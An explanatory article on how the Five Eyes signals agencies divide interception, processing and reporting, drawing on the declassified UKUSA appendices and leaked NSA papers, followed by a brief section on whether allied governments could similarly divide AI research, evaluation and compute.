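# How the Five Eyes divide signals collection, and whether allies could divide AI work the same way

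## What are the Five Eyes agencies, and what does it mean to divide collection?

The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It centres on signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting communications and other electronic signals, such as radar emissions. Documents from the 1950s call the communications part COMINT. The five countries' signals agencies divide collection by region, target and technique, and they exchange most of what they gather. Officials tend to call the Five Eyes a "partnership" and avoid "alliance". Vucetic (2021), a political scientist at the University of Ottawa, points out that the founding agreement never mentions military cooperation.

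The American agency is the National Security Agency (NSA), the largest of the five. Its counterparts are Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Canada's Communications Security Establishment (CSE), the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB). The NSA calls these four "second parties". It calls agencies of other states, which have narrower agreements, "third parties".

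Much of the evidence on how the agencies divide the work is decades old and uses names they have since dropped. Australia's are the most confusing because ASD has had four earlier names but only two abbreviations, according to its *From a Bureau in Melbourne to a Directorate in Canberra* (2022): DSB (Defence Signals Bureau, Defence Signals Branch) and DSD (Defence Signals Division, Defence Signals Directorate). Canada's agency used the public title Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSEC) from September 2007 until the summer of 2014, but its legal name remained CSE, according to *The Fifth Estate* (2015), a post on Lux Ex Umbra, Bill Robinson's blog about the agency.

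| Country | Agency today | Earlier names |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NSA (since 1952) | Armed Forces Security Agency |
| United Kingdom | GCHQ | Government Code and Cypher School (from 1919) |
| Canada | CSE (since 1975) | Communications Branch of the National Research Council, CBNRC (1946–1975); public title CSEC (2007–2014) |
| Australia | ASD (since 2013) | Defence Signals Bureau, DSB (1947); Defence Signals Branch, DSB (1949); Defence Signals Division, DSD (1964); Defence Signals Directorate, DSD (1977) |
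| New Zealand | GCSB (since 1977) | New Zealand Combined Signals Organisation, NZCSO (1955–1977) |

The governments were slow to admit to any of this. Australia declared the existence of its agency in 1977. Canada followed in 1983, nine years after a television documentary exposed its agency (CSE, *Timeline*). New Zealand's prime minister acknowledged GCSB's signals role in 1984 (GCSB, *Our history*). The agreement behind the partnership stayed secret for longer. ASD's *Intelligence partnerships* dates its disclosure to 2005, but *Interception Capabilities 2000*, the journalist Duncan Campbell's 1999 report to the European Parliament, had already quoted an Australian government confirmation from March 1999. The texts, which span 1940 to 1956, came out in 2010 (NSA, *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available*, 2010). For later decades, the public has to rely mostly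 on journalists, leaks and a few official histories.

The partnership grew out of the Second World War. According to NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*, the US Army and the US Navy each built separate links with the British and the Dominions, and in 1943 the British codebreakers and the US War Department put some of this cooperation in writing. On 5 March 1946 the two sides signed a peacetime agreement, at first called BRUSA and from 1952 UKUSA. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined over the following decade, with Britain as their sponsor. Official sources give different dates for when they joined. NSA gives 1948 for Canada and 1956 for Australia and New Zealand, CSE gives 1953 for Australia, and the Australian National Intelligence Community's web page *Our partnerships* gives 1955 for all three. Each date probably marks a different step between informal recognition and formal acceptance.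 The name "Five Eyes" came later, from the marking "US/UK/AUS/CAN/NZL EYES ONLY" on shared reports.

### From the antenna to the reader

In the mid-1960s, ships sending short-wave radio messages in the Pacific were a major target for New Zealand's interception station at Waiouru, on the North Island's volcanic plateau. The best account of the station is *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (Filer, 2019), which draws on agency records, a draft history by GCSB's first director and a 1996 book by the journalist Nicky Hager. Campbell's report describes the stages that Waiouru did not handle.

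Before a station collects any signals, ministries state what they want to know, and an agency turns those requests into tasks for particular stations. The station at Waiouru, in New Zealand, took its tasks from the Australian agency in Melbourne. One staff member told Hager that the station had no significant say in priorities or targets.

The next step is access, the ability to intercept the signal. For the ship's message, this requires an aerial within range and an operator listening on headphones. Waiouru kept operators on watch around the clock, in eight-hour shifts. In other cases, access may come from a cable, a satellite station, an embassy or a legal power over a telephone company.

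Collection is narrower than interception, because an agency intercepts much that it never keeps. Campbell describes a station studying a newly launched communications satellite. The station intercepts everything the satellite sends to the ground, identifies the channels that carry television or other material of no interest, and drops them. The rest is raw traffic, which is intercepted material that nobody has yet analysed.

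Processing puts raw traffic into a standard format and labels it. In the notation Campbell describes, two letters identified the country whose communications were intercepted and a third gave the class of message, so FRD meant French diplomatic and ITD meant Italian diplomatic. If the text is in cipher, cryptanalysts try to break it. Linguists then translate it or summarize it in a "gist". A message that nobody can read may still be useful, since its call signs, frequency and timing can show who is in contact with whom. Specialists call the study of these details traffic analysis.

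An analyst then compares the message with other information and writes a report, the end product. Finally, the report goes to officials with the right clearance. In Wellington, a "Distribution Officer" at Defence Headquarters ran an office that Hager likened to a high-security mailroom. It received reports from overseas agencies and passed them on, mainly to chiefs of staff and intelligence directors. The partners also restrict what a report may contain. For example, New Zealand officials had instructions to replace the names of the other partners' citizens and companies with phrases like "a Canadian citizen".

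The basic stages have changed little since then. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) models NSA's process as extracting signals, filtering them, storing the items of interest, analysing them and disseminating the results.

### Where the work can split

Waiouru intercepted the ship's message and sent the raw data to Melbourne, and Wellington later received finished reports from abroad. New Zealand therefore collected the signals and read the results, while its partners did most of the work in between. But according to the annual reports that Filer cites, the New Zealanders knew one military target's communications well enough to spot changes of frequency and call sign, which is a kind of analysis.

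The agencies have also divided the work at other points. By CSE's account, Canada's agency opened in September 1946 but began to process its own intercepts only in September 1948. Any earlier Canadian intercepts presumably went to a partner. Campbell reports that in the 1980s NSA processed French diplomatic traffic at Chicksands in England, while GCHQ deciphered Italian diplomatic messages at Cheltenham. Agencies can also divide interception itself. After 1988 Britain bought capacity on American interception satellites so that it could choose some targets for its own national purposes, and GCHQ staff at NSA's Menwith Hill station, also in England, helped to task and operate the satellites.

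*Five Eyes*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay by David Gioe, Michael Goodman and David Schaefer, quotes the 1946 agreement in which the founders agreed to exchange the products of six operations. These include collecting traffic, traffic analysis, cryptanalysis, and decryption and translation. A partner can therefore contribute at one stage without being able to do the others. The essay also quotes a former head of MI5, Britain's Security Service, as saying that readers of the resulting intelligence in London and Washington seldom know which country supplied the access or the report.

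A statement such as "Australia covers Indonesia" can mean several things. Australian stations may intercept Indonesian signals and pass the raw traffic to others. Australian analysts may have the reporting responsibility (the duty to write the reports on a target) for signals that an American satellite picked up. Or Australia may do both. Each of these is a division of effort, meaning an understanding between agencies about which of them collects, processes or reports on a given target. The arrangement affects what happens when a partner drops out. If that partner only intercepted signals, the others keep their linguists and analysts but have less to read, whereas if it only wrote reports, signals keep arriving and a backlog of unreported signals builds up.

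### Why location gave access

Short-wave signals travel thousands of miles by bouncing between the ground and the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere. Before 1960, most international communications went this way, apart from those on landlines between neighbouring countries. But each station picks up only some of these signals. A 1954 technical report rated Waiouru as of marginal value to the five-nation effort because the main targets were beyond the range of its aged equipment. Yet the station could later intercept a wide range of foreign signals, and the partners sometimes asked it to take over a signal that another allied station could not receive clearly because of atmospheric conditions. A second site can therefore be useful even when a partner already covers the target. Higher-frequency radio does not bounce like this. The European Parliament's 2001 inquiry into ECHELON, the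 partners' reputed system for intercepting civilian communications, concluded that a listener on the ground must be within about 100 kilometres of such a transmission, for instance in an embassy or on a ship.

Satellites changed where the partners needed stations. A communications satellite in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 kilometres above the equator, appears to stand still and sends its signals down to a fixed area called its footprint. A large enough dish can receive them anywhere inside the footprint but not outside it. The widest beams of Intelsat, which ran the main international network, each covered about a third of the earth. Two stations could therefore cover much of the network when systematic interception began in 1971. Campbell describes one at Morwenstow in Cornwall for the Atlantic and Indian Ocean satellites and another at Yakima, in Washington State, for the Pacific. Higher-frequency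 beams can be far narrower, so a station has to be in the right region to receive them. Between 1985 and 1995 the partners built new stations in Puerto Rico, Canada, Western Australia and New Zealand.

The European Parliament argued from facts like these that no single place receives every satellite, and that none of the five states could run a global system alone. Its case was circumstantial, since the agencies disclosed almost nothing and the inquiry had to reason from the positions and sizes of antennas. The second conclusion is a little too strong, because a state without territory in the right place can negotiate for a site, as the United States did in Germany, Italy and Turkey. But a satellite station is too large to hide, so a negotiated site depends on the host government's consent. Britain's remaining colonies and bases were therefore particularly valuable to the Americans, who could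 receive the results from GCHQ stations in places such as Hong Kong, Oman and Cyprus without having any staff or equipment there.

Cables are easiest to tap where they come ashore, and the state that owns the shore decides who may tap them there. The first undersea telegraph and telephone cables between Europe and America landed in Newfoundland, and the links to Asia ran via Australia because the signal needed strengthening. Cables can also be tapped at sea. In October 1971 an American submarine recorded traffic from a Soviet military cable in the Sea of Okhotsk, using coils that divers wrapped around the cable. The Parliament's inquiry judged this method far too expensive for routine use, and thought that the newest fibre-optic cables could be tapped only at their ends. By 2001 fibre-optic cables were also taking direct routes that bypassed Australia and New Zealand.

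An advantage of this kind can disappear. New Zealand opened its satellite station at Waihopai in 1989, partly to depend less on other countries' intelligence. In November 2021 the GCSB announced that it would take the dishes down (GCSB, 2021). Over the previous year they had contributed to less than 0.5 percent of the bureau's reports. The station stayed open for other work.

### The same question about AI

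Governments that already share intelligence could also divide work on artificial intelligence, above all on frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The three kinds of work that matter here are research, evaluation and providing compute. Research is the search for new knowledge and methods, such as a way to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is about to deceive its user. Evaluation means testing what a model can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold, for example by having specialists try to get it to explain how to make a biological weapon. Some governments have an AI institute for this, a public body that tests and studies advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run a model. An example would be a data centre in Canada where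 British researchers train a model.

This work divides into stages, much as signals intelligence does. To evaluate a model, somebody has to get access to it, usually from the company that built it, and somebody has to design the tests, supply the machines to run them, and write up the results. "Britain tests models for biological risks" would therefore leave unclear which stages Britain handles, just as "Australia covers Indonesia" does for Australia. Geography matters more for some parts of AI work than for others. A tester can reach a model over a network from almost anywhere, if its owner allows it, but a data centre is in one country, subject to that country's laws and dependent on its electricity supply.

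Dividing this work would spare each ally from having to do everything itself, and would give each one something the others need. Each ally would also give up, or never build, some skills and machines it might one day want. That could bind the allies together, or it could leave each of them exposed when a partner fails or withdraws.

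## What do the agreements say about dividing the work?

The UKUSA Agreement commits the American and British agencies to exchange almost everything they collect, but it does not assign either of them a fixed share of the work. They could divide tasks informally, but both kept receiving the intercepted signals. Canada, Australia and New Zealand had narrower terms.

Most of the evidence comes from a file of papers from Britain's London Signal Intelligence Board, LSIB (1955), part of NSA's 2010 release. That board and its American counterpart, the United States Communications Intelligence Board (USCIB), stood above the agencies and decided policy. The directors of GCHQ and NSA increasingly settled technical matters between themselves. The agreement itself has thirteen short paragraphs, and the working detail is in lettered appendices, some with their own annexures.

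The public version of this agreement is a late draft. According to its cover note of 10 October 1956, representatives of NSA and GCHQ had "informally agreed" the text, NSA would now reconsider it, and the American board would then propose it formally to the British one. The text is often misdated to 1955. NSA lists it under 10 May 1955, and *Newly Disclosed NSA Documents Shed Further Light on Five Eyes Alliance* (Kim and Perlin, 2019) treats it as concluded that year. But 10 May 1955 is the date of a short note at the front of the file, which let the two directors change certain appendices while the boards prepared a general revision.

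This matters little for the main paragraphs, because the drafters changed as little as possible and, as Kim and Perlin note, the wording is nearly identical to that of 1946. The appendices differ more.

| Part | Subject | Standing of the released text |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs 4, 5 and 12 | Exchange, withholding, termination | Draft of October 1956, close to the 1946 original |
| Appendix C | Collection and production | Draft of October 1956, with its main clauses carried over from 1948 |
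| Appendix E | Codebreaking | In force from 1 January 1955 |
| Appendix J, Annexure J1 | Commonwealth partners | Text that the two directors had agreed by April 1955 |
| Appendix Q | Collaboration in war | Draft of October 1956, largely rewritten |

### What the two sides promised each other

Paragraph 4 covers the products of the work, from intercepted traffic to translations. The two sides share these without restriction unless one asks to exclude something and the other agrees. Paragraph 5 covers methods and techniques, such as a new way of attacking a cipher. Either side may withhold these when its "special interests" require it, but it must notify the other and describe what it is withholding in enough detail, by its own judgement, to convey the significance. In both paragraphs, the parties state that they intend to keep exceptions to the absolute minimum.

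An agency thus needs its partner's consent to withhold a result, but only has to notify the partner to withhold a method. An agency could in principle receive every message its partner decrypted from a foreign system without learning how to break that system itself.

Under paragraph 12, either side may end the whole agreement at any time by giving notice, if it thinks doing so best serves its interests. The paragraph sets no notice period. Ending only part of the agreement requires both sides to consent, so a government that disliked one part of the exchange had to accept it, persuade its partner to end it, or leave the agreement altogether.

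Appendix C says the purpose of the joint arrangements is to get "maximum advantage" from the combined personnel and facilities of both parties. Under the next clause, each side makes available to the other, "continuously, currently, and without request", all its raw traffic, end product and technical material. (Technical material includes data on foreign cipher systems, radio procedures and methods of collection.) This clause provides for copying material, not for each agency to specialise in what it does best. Because exchange is automatic, an agency does not have to know that a message exists to receive it. Each side also shares information about its present and planned activities, priorities and facilities. If both followed this rule, each would usually learn in advance that the other meant to close a station or drop a target.

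Under Appendix H, the agencies keep exclusive telecommunications links to move raw traffic quickly. Appendix I normally gives each side's liaison officers unrestricted access to the parts of the other's agency that produce communications intelligence, except where those parts hold material outside the exchange.

The 1956 agreement mentions a broad division of tasks between the two countries only in Appendix Q, which deals with war. Under that appendix, the directors only have to consider whether such a division is necessary and feasible. The appendix lists it with other measures, such as lending staff and equipment or merging selected units. Each country also remains free to run its own organisation and to take up any task relevant to its interests worldwide.

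### Why they would not allocate codebreaking

The founders seriously considered a formal division. NSA's *Regulations for the Coordination of British-U.S. Cryptanalysis, Traffic Analysis, and Associated Techniques* (1946), a draft from the month before the agreement, contains two rival schemes for one.

Under one scheme, a permanent committee, acting only by unanimous consent, would allocate foreign cipher systems between the two countries. A system would go to the country with a primary national interest in it, or to both if both claimed one. The committee would assign other valuable systems to wherever the work could be done best, and try to keep technically related systems together. For low-value systems, the first consideration would be which country needed them for training. Under the rival scheme, each country would be responsible for all codebreaking tasks, and would pass a task to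 the other, by agreement, only when it lacked the people or equipment for it.

Even under the committee scheme, each country could work on any system of any foreign country, as long as it put its own allocated systems first when resources were short. A country could also hand a system back by telling the committee that it lacked the interest or facilities. The committee would then offer the system to the other country, which could refuse it.

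NSA's *Tabular Comparison of Appendices to U.S.-British Comint Agreement* sets the appendices the two sides adopted in 1946 beside those they adopted in 1948. Under the 1946 introduction, the centres would make "all possible division of labour" and gradually integrate their work more fully, once telecommunications were good enough for each to receive the other's results quickly.

By 1948 the parties had become less willing to commit themselves. They wrote that neither side could accept "formal and fixed commitments" to particular tasks, because each side's activities had to suit its own needs. A fixed allocation would stop an agency from shifting its effort when it wanted to, or when the officials who used its reports required it. The parties still considered an informal, flexible allocation possible and desirable, and either side could change it when necessary, sometimes without warning.

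This informal system came with three conditions. An agency that accepted a task would send the other its end product. If it had to give the task up, it would say so as soon as possible. And if an agency handed over a task for which it had been intercepting signals that nobody else could get, it would make every effort to keep intercepting them. The third condition means that one agency can intercept signals while the other analyzes them. For example, if only an American station can hear a certain transmitter and GCHQ takes over the analysis, NSA should keep the station listening, because otherwise GCHQ would have no signals to analyze.

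Appendix E, which covers coordination and the exchange of information on "cryptanalysis and associated techniques", applies the same thinking to codebreaking. Its first paragraph is the clearest statement on dividing work in the released papers. It says that giving one side sole responsibility for major tasks is "undesirable and impracticable" as a main principle. But to cover foreign ciphers as widely as possible, the two agencies are to exchange proposals for eliminating duplication. They take on new tasks, and change the status of old ones, by suggestion and mutual arrangement.

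Under the second paragraph, the agencies continue to exchange all raw traffic, however they informally allocate the work. The only exception appears to be when one side agrees to forgo its copy.

The directors could rewrite these rules without a treaty or even a full meeting of the boards. USCIB's *Revision of UKUSA Appendices (Appendix "E")* (1955) records that the American board agreed to let the directors change technical appendices by mutual agreement, provided its members were notified of every change in writing. The directors then chose 1 January 1955 as the starting date for the new version. According to a minute in LSIB's file, holders of the 1951 version were to keep it until the boards had formally agreed to the new one.

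### Dividing tasks without dividing the raw material

Appendix E depends on a distinction between access to the raw material and the work of breaking ciphers, analysing messages and writing reports. NSA and GCHQ were willing to divide the work loosely, but in general they refused to divide access.

Suppose both agencies have been working on one country's diplomatic cipher. They agree that GCHQ will continue and NSA will move its codebreakers to other work. GCHQ sends NSA its translations, but NSA also keeps receiving the raw intercepts. A year later, GCHQ needs its staff for something more urgent and drops the task. NSA can assign a new team, which starts with a year of messages already in its files. If the agencies had divided the raw intercepts as well as the work, the team would have had to ask for those messages or start without them.

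The same arrangement helps when the partner is still doing the work. An agency that holds the original messages can check a translation it doubts. It can also look for things its partner had no reason to notice, such as a passing reference to a third country that matters only in Washington. And it can return to the target without having to explain why.

This protection has limits. Stored traffic is of little use to an agency that no longer has anyone who can read the language or break the cipher. The exchange of technical material makes it easier to restart that work, though paragraph 5 allows a partner to withhold a method. More seriously, the arrangement offers little protection if a partner stops intercepting. If Britain had given notice under paragraph 12, NSA would have kept its stored traffic but lost anything new that only British stations could receive.

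Interception was also the hardest stage to avoid dividing, because it depended on where each side's stations were. Under the 1948 appendices that NSA reproduces, the two sides had to divide direction-finding work (locating a transmitter by taking bearings on it) in a way that followed "naturally" from the stations' locations and existing tasks. To coordinate interception more generally, they exchanged reports of results, lists of each station's tasks, and messages about major changes in coverage. They meant to remove avoidable duplication, but accepted that some should stay where two stations together would capture a signal more completely and accurately, where it was needed for training, or where exchange alone could not meet both sides' needs.

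The later stages had different rules. In 1948 the parties concluded that they could not set a general rule for dividing responsibility for traffic analysis. Instead, they would exchange partly or fully processed material to reduce repeated work. Each agency translated what its own readers needed and sent the translations to the other. The agencies did not normally exchange messages they had decrypted but not translated, although either could request them. Automatic exchange was therefore more extensive for raw traffic and finished product than for material at the stages in between.

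Copying everything also took staff time. The 1946 appendices allowed the parties to modify the exchange if it took up too many of their people. The 1948 version has only a general clause on review, but Appendix E still let either agency save effort by giving up its copy of traffic it did not want. How often they did so is unknown. If they did it routinely, the protection described here was weaker than it appears from the text.

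### Narrower terms for the junior partners

Appendix J covers the Commonwealth countries other than Britain. Of these, Canada, Australia and New Zealand counted as collaborating countries, which were neither parties to the agreement nor third parties. The American board could make arrangements with a Commonwealth agency only through the British board or with its prior approval, so Australia and New Zealand dealt with the Americans largely through London. Canada was the exception, since the Americans needed only to obtain British views before completing an arrangement with Ottawa.

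The exchange with these countries was also narrower. NSA and GCHQ agreed to pass them technical material only if it was relevant to their agencies' tasks, unless the two parties agreed otherwise. The director of GCHQ or NSA decided what was relevant, and the agency that produced the material could add restrictions.

Annexure J1 adds the terms for Australia and New Zealand. It centres on the Defence Signals Branch in Melbourne, which gave the New Zealand station at Waiouru its tasks. The branch was a joint British, Australian and New Zealand organisation with a mixed staff, under the Australian Department of Defence. The annexure contrasts it with the Canadian agency in Ottawa, calling Melbourne "not a purely national centre". The Australian and New Zealand authorities agreed the branch's tasks with the British board, and GCHQ controlled technical matters.

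GCHQ had to notify NSA before agreeing to any new or altered task for Melbourne. NSA then determined which of Melbourne's tasks fell within the field of collaboration, and NSA and Melbourne exchanged raw material, technical material and end product directly on those tasks. NSA also supplied material on other subjects that it judged relevant to Melbourne's work. These exchanges were to be complete, but in special circumstances either agency could withhold material at its own discretion. NSA and GCHQ, by contrast, could withhold a product from each other only with the other's agreement.

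Melbourne's access to raw material depended on its tasks, which is close to the reverse of the rule in Appendix E. An Australian analyst would receive American intercepts on subjects that NSA and GCHQ had put on Melbourne's list, but had no general claim to the rest. To take up a new target, Australia would first need to agree the task with London, and it might well start without the older traffic that NSA and GCHQ both held. Checking a partner's report on a subject outside its list would also be harder. In return, Melbourne received American raw material that its own stations might never have been able to collect.

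These terms came out of a conference of the three sides in Melbourne in September 1953. NSA's *Implementation of Melbourne Tripartite Conference Recommendations* (1954) reports that the agency's director went ahead with the recommendations before the appendices were revised. Australia was to subscribe to the new text afterwards. USCIB's *Revision of Appendix "J" to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955) records a further limit that the British board later suggested, under which the junior authorities would subscribe only to Annexure J1 and merely be told what was in Appendix J. The name of those authorities is blanked out in the released copy, but they were presumably Australia's, and perhaps New Zealand's.

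The wording changed after 1955. Under the October 1956 draft, NSA and GCHQ would write the technical procedures for NSA's dealings with Melbourne, and Melbourne had no stated role. NSA has also released a version of Annexure J1 dated 13 February 1961, so the 1955 terms are not a reliable guide to the relationship in later decades.

### From written rules to personal contact

The October 1956 cover note records that NSA and GCHQ agreed not to "over-formalise" technical matters and to continue exchanging signals and letters directly. They did think a series of working papers was advisable, and suggested "division of cover" and "reporting policy" as two of its subjects. Assignments would therefore be set out in papers well below the level of the agreement, and the two agencies could change those papers without going back to their boards.

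Later evidence comes mainly from records that NSA released after the campaign group Privacy International and a Yale Law School clinic sued for them in 2017. Kim and Perlin describe and quote these records. In a December 1985 review of its relationship with GCHQ, NSA found that the 1946 agreement was so general that only a few proper nouns had needed changing. But the appendices had multiplied, and the two agencies had added many memoranda of agreement or understanding. They also had formal documents called Divisions of Effort.

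Yet according to the review, a "significant amount" of the division had grown out of "personal contact and exchange" rather than from any such document. For each target of mutual interest, the agencies formed an understanding about collection, processing and reporting. Each agency had analysts working inside the other's headquarters, staff at every level visited constantly, and senior managers met at conferences, usually once a year. GCHQ also had direct access to NSA computer systems.

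This is roughly the flexible system that the parties had described in 1948. Two analysts who know each other can shift a task in an afternoon, but no one may have a full list of who is doing what. NSA ran into this problem in the early 1990s, when congressional staff, the Defense Department and the General Accounting Office were reviewing its foreign relationships. In November 1993 its Operations Directorate reported that no single document was detailed enough to serve as the agreement with Britain, and that listing everything the two agencies shared would take too many hours of work. The directorate proposed instead to list what they did not share, which would be easier because sharing was the default. It would also list exchanges that might have to change and new ones that might be worth starting.

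A follow-up memorandum in January 1994 asked NSA's divisions to supply copies of any Divisions of Effort with GCHQ "where possible", which suggests that headquarters did not have a complete set. If so, NSA would have struggled to say quickly which tasks it had left to Britain and what it would have to take over if GCHQ stopped doing them.

In a 1997 background paper for President Clinton, NSA repeated that exchange with Britain was unrestricted apart from specific exclusions. NSA also stated that some GCHQ facilities, units or other assets (the noun is blacked out) existed "solely to satisfy NSA tasking". Kim and Perlin take this as a sign that NSA was outsourcing some of its work. The statement does not show that GCHQ had sole responsibility for any target, since NSA could also have been receiving the raw traffic.

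The other record is an NSA directive of August 2012 on all four second parties. They collaborate with NSA on a wide range of targets, and memoranda or Divisions of Effort, which go to NSA's policy office, list the specific targets and the degree of collaboration. The partners get raw traffic, technical material and reports from the American effort "on mutual targets". This limit is closer to Melbourne's terms in 1955 than to Appendix C's promise of all raw traffic. But the directive covers the four partners together in general terms, so it may describe a minimum, and Britain may still receive more.

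### What is still redacted

The public can read most of the general rules but few of the assignments made under them. In the 1955 version of Appendix E, everything after the opening paragraphs is blank, including the tables. The 1946 and 1948 versions are entirely blanked out in NSA's comparison. Kim and Perlin report that Annex C of the 1985 review, "Details of UKUSA Division of Effort", is also fully redacted. The plans for moving units in an emergency have gaps too. Even the title of one annexure to those plans is withheld in The National Archives' catalogue entry for the British copy of the file, *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement (Third Edition)*.

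Redactions sometimes cover information that is already public. When NSA released the April 1955 draft of Appendix J in 2014, it removed the names of Canada, Australia and New Zealand from passages that had been public since 2010.

The most important gap may be Appendix K, whose text is missing from the released comparison. In 1948 the parties promised to exchange all raw traffic "except as otherwise agreed in Appendix K", and they made a similar exception for translations. Without the appendix, readers cannot tell how much traffic the two sides kept out of an exchange they called unrestricted.

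## Which agency covers which regions and signals?

Australia and New Zealand have the clearest regional roles in the Five Eyes. According to leaked documents, Australia's agency is solely responsible for reporting on Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, and New Zealand's is responsible for an area in the South-West Pacific. Canada offers the NSA access to places the Americans cannot reach, but the public copies of the documents do not name those places. There is good evidence that Britain specializes in tapping undersea cables, but little evidence that it has its own region. The United States appears to work everywhere.

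The governments blacked out the assignments in the agreements they released, so nearly all of this comes from files that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists in 2013. The most useful are short papers in which an NSA desk officer set out what the agency gave a partner and what it got back. Journalists have published the papers on Australia, Canada and New Zealand, but none on Britain. Other details come from *SIDtoday*, an internal NSA newsletter that tended to be upbeat. Both kinds of document describe partners by their value to NSA, so they would leave out work that a partner did only for its own government. They are also old, since the files end in 2013.

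### Australia and New Zealand

Australia's responsibility for targets in the Pacific area is the best-documented assignment in the partnership. According to NSA's April 2013 paper on Australia, the two agencies had "agreed to specific divisions of effort" that made the Australians solely responsible for reporting on several of these targets, including Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. The paper gives Australia's language skills and geographic access as the reasons. A 2003 NSA newsletter item, *How SIGINT's Done Down Under!*, named the same three countries.

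However, the assignment covers only reporting, so NSA could still have held the raw traffic. The paper does not mention whether NSA kept its own analysts who could take over.

Australia also contributed stations at Geraldton, on the west coast, and Darwin, in the north, which gave access to commercial, foreign and domestic satellites. Three more sites, which the paper does not name, intercepted short-wave radio and took bearings on transmitters. Australians also staffed the operations floor at Pine Gap, the joint American-Australian facility near Alice Springs, where about half the personnel in 2003 were NSA employees. The Australian agency also gave NSA access to terrorism-related communications collected inside Australia, presumably through Australian legal powers rather than aerials.

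In March 2015, The Intercept and the *New Zealand Herald* jointly reported on documents that give New Zealand's GCSB an "area of responsibility" in the South-West Pacific. Its targets there included Fiji, Tonga, Samoa, Vanuatu, the Solomon Islands, Kiribati, Tuvalu and Nauru, as well as the French territories of New Caledonia and French Polynesia. A New Zealand intelligence source confirmed the details to the newspaper and added that GCSB monitored ministers, senior officials and non-governmental organisations in these countries.

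GCSB's full target list was much longer, with 20 or more countries by the New Zealand Herald's count. NSA's April 2013 paper on New Zealand, quoted by the newspaper, credits GCSB with collection on China, Pakistan, India, Iran, Antarctica and the Pacific islands. It also lists the diplomatic communications of Japan, North Korea, Vietnam and South American states.

GCSB may be the smallest of the five agencies, but many of these targets needed no separate effort. For example, about 20 nations have year-round bases in Antarctica, and most use the same few satellite links, which the station at Waihopai could intercept. GCSB also listened from posts hidden in New Zealand's embassies and high commissions, and its staff translated and analysed material that other partners had intercepted.

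New Zealand "provides collection", whereas in the Australian paper, Australia is responsible for reporting. This difference suggests that other agencies often wrote up what GCSB gathered. In one case from March 2013, GCSB was trying to restart the use of NSA malware against a target in a Southeast Asian country, and was working on a way to transfer the data to NSA. The *Herald*'s reporters concluded that GCSB ran the operation for the Americans. That is plausible, but GCSB would also have needed a transfer link for ordinary sharing.

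Some New Zealand assignments seem to have begun as offers to fill a gap. According to NSA's *SID's Antipodal Colleagues* (2003), GCSB had recently offered to target Burma and Bangladesh, suspected terrorist havens that the partners knew little about. Part of the 2013 picture is certainly out of date, since GCSB announced in 2021 that it would take down Waihopai's dishes.

### Canada

According to NSA's April 2013 paper on Canada, the Canadian agency shared its "unique geographic access" to areas unavailable to the United States, opened covert sites at NSA's request, and cooperated with NSA in targeting approximately 20 high-priority countries. The names of the areas and countries are blacked out in the published copy.

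Many writers take Canada's region to be the Arctic. *The Value of Intelligence Sharing for Canada* (Rouleau, 2020), a paper by an officer studying at the Canadian Forces College, gives Arctic signals collection as an example of Canada's niche. The Arctic probably was Canada's niche in the Cold War, when northern Canada was a good place to listen to the northern Soviet Union. But "unavailable to the United States" describes diplomatic posts better than the Arctic, because the Americans have Alaska. In 2013 Canada had an embassy in Cuba and the United States did not, though no public document names Cuba as one of the sites.

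Moffa, Canada's liaison officer at NSA, wrote *Communications Security Establishment (CSE)* (2003) with NSA's Canada desk. The article credits CSE with "unique accesses" that arose from both "geographical and technical niches". It describes the agency's past contribution as mastering the Cold War threat and its current one as mastering the global information infrastructure, meaning the world's communications networks. CSE planned to put 40 percent of its signals intelligence resources into security work such as counterterrorism. Ten years before the Snowden leaks, Canada was already presenting itself as a specialist in networks more than in a region.

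Historians also treat Canada's contribution as a specialism. In a University of Calgary master's thesis based on declassified archives, Robson (2015) argues that a comparative advantage in signals intelligence made Canada valuable to two much larger partners. Gibson and James (2026), in *Canada the Arctic Circle and Grand Strategy*, call for an independent Canadian foreign intelligence service, which they think would raise Canada's value to the Five Eyes and be especially useful in the Arctic. Their paper is a proposal, so it isn't evidence of what CSE collects there now.

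### Britain and the United States

Britain's special contribution is access to undersea cables, many of which come ashore on its coast. In 2013 The Guardian reported, citing GCHQ documents, that the agency had the "biggest internet access" of the Five Eyes. The Intercept (2014), previewing reports by British and German media, wrote that GCHQ's collection of internet data from undersea cables rose 7,000-fold in the five years to 2012.

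An internal GCHQ page describes TEMPORA, a system that stores internet traffic for a limited time so that analysts can search it. At three processing centres, TEMPORA could handle 46 links of 10 gigabits per second each. More than 300 GCHQ analysts and about 250 NSA analysts had access, so nearly half the people who could search this British collection were American.

The station at Bude in Cornwall, which Campbell called Morwenstow, shows how the technique changed. It opened to intercept satellite communications, but it also sits near where submarine cables land. *Enemies of the Internet 2014*, a report by the campaign group Reporters Without Borders, notes that the NSA put £15.5 million into redeveloping the station and that it became the pilot site for TEMPORA.

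The evidence that Britain was assigned a region is much weaker. Open Rights Group's *Global surveillance* (2020) quotes a leaked description of WINDSTOP, an NSA programme run mainly with Britain, which refers to "unprecedented access to communications into and out of Europe and the Middle East". NSA slides on surveillance in Europe and Africa list the agency's reliance on GCHQ collection. Both documents suggest that NSA relied on Britain for these regions, but neither assigns them to GCHQ. NSA might have relied on Britain simply because of where the cables run.

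Other sources are vague about who covers what. NSA's *The UKUSA SIGINT Relationship* (2006), an anniversary article by a liaison officer in London, lists joint successes against targets from the Warsaw Pact to A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network. It names shared sites in both countries but does not describe a regional split. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2023), from the parliamentary body that oversees Britain's agencies, describes partnerships as a way to share burdens and gain access to capabilities that Britain lacks, but does not identify those capabilities.

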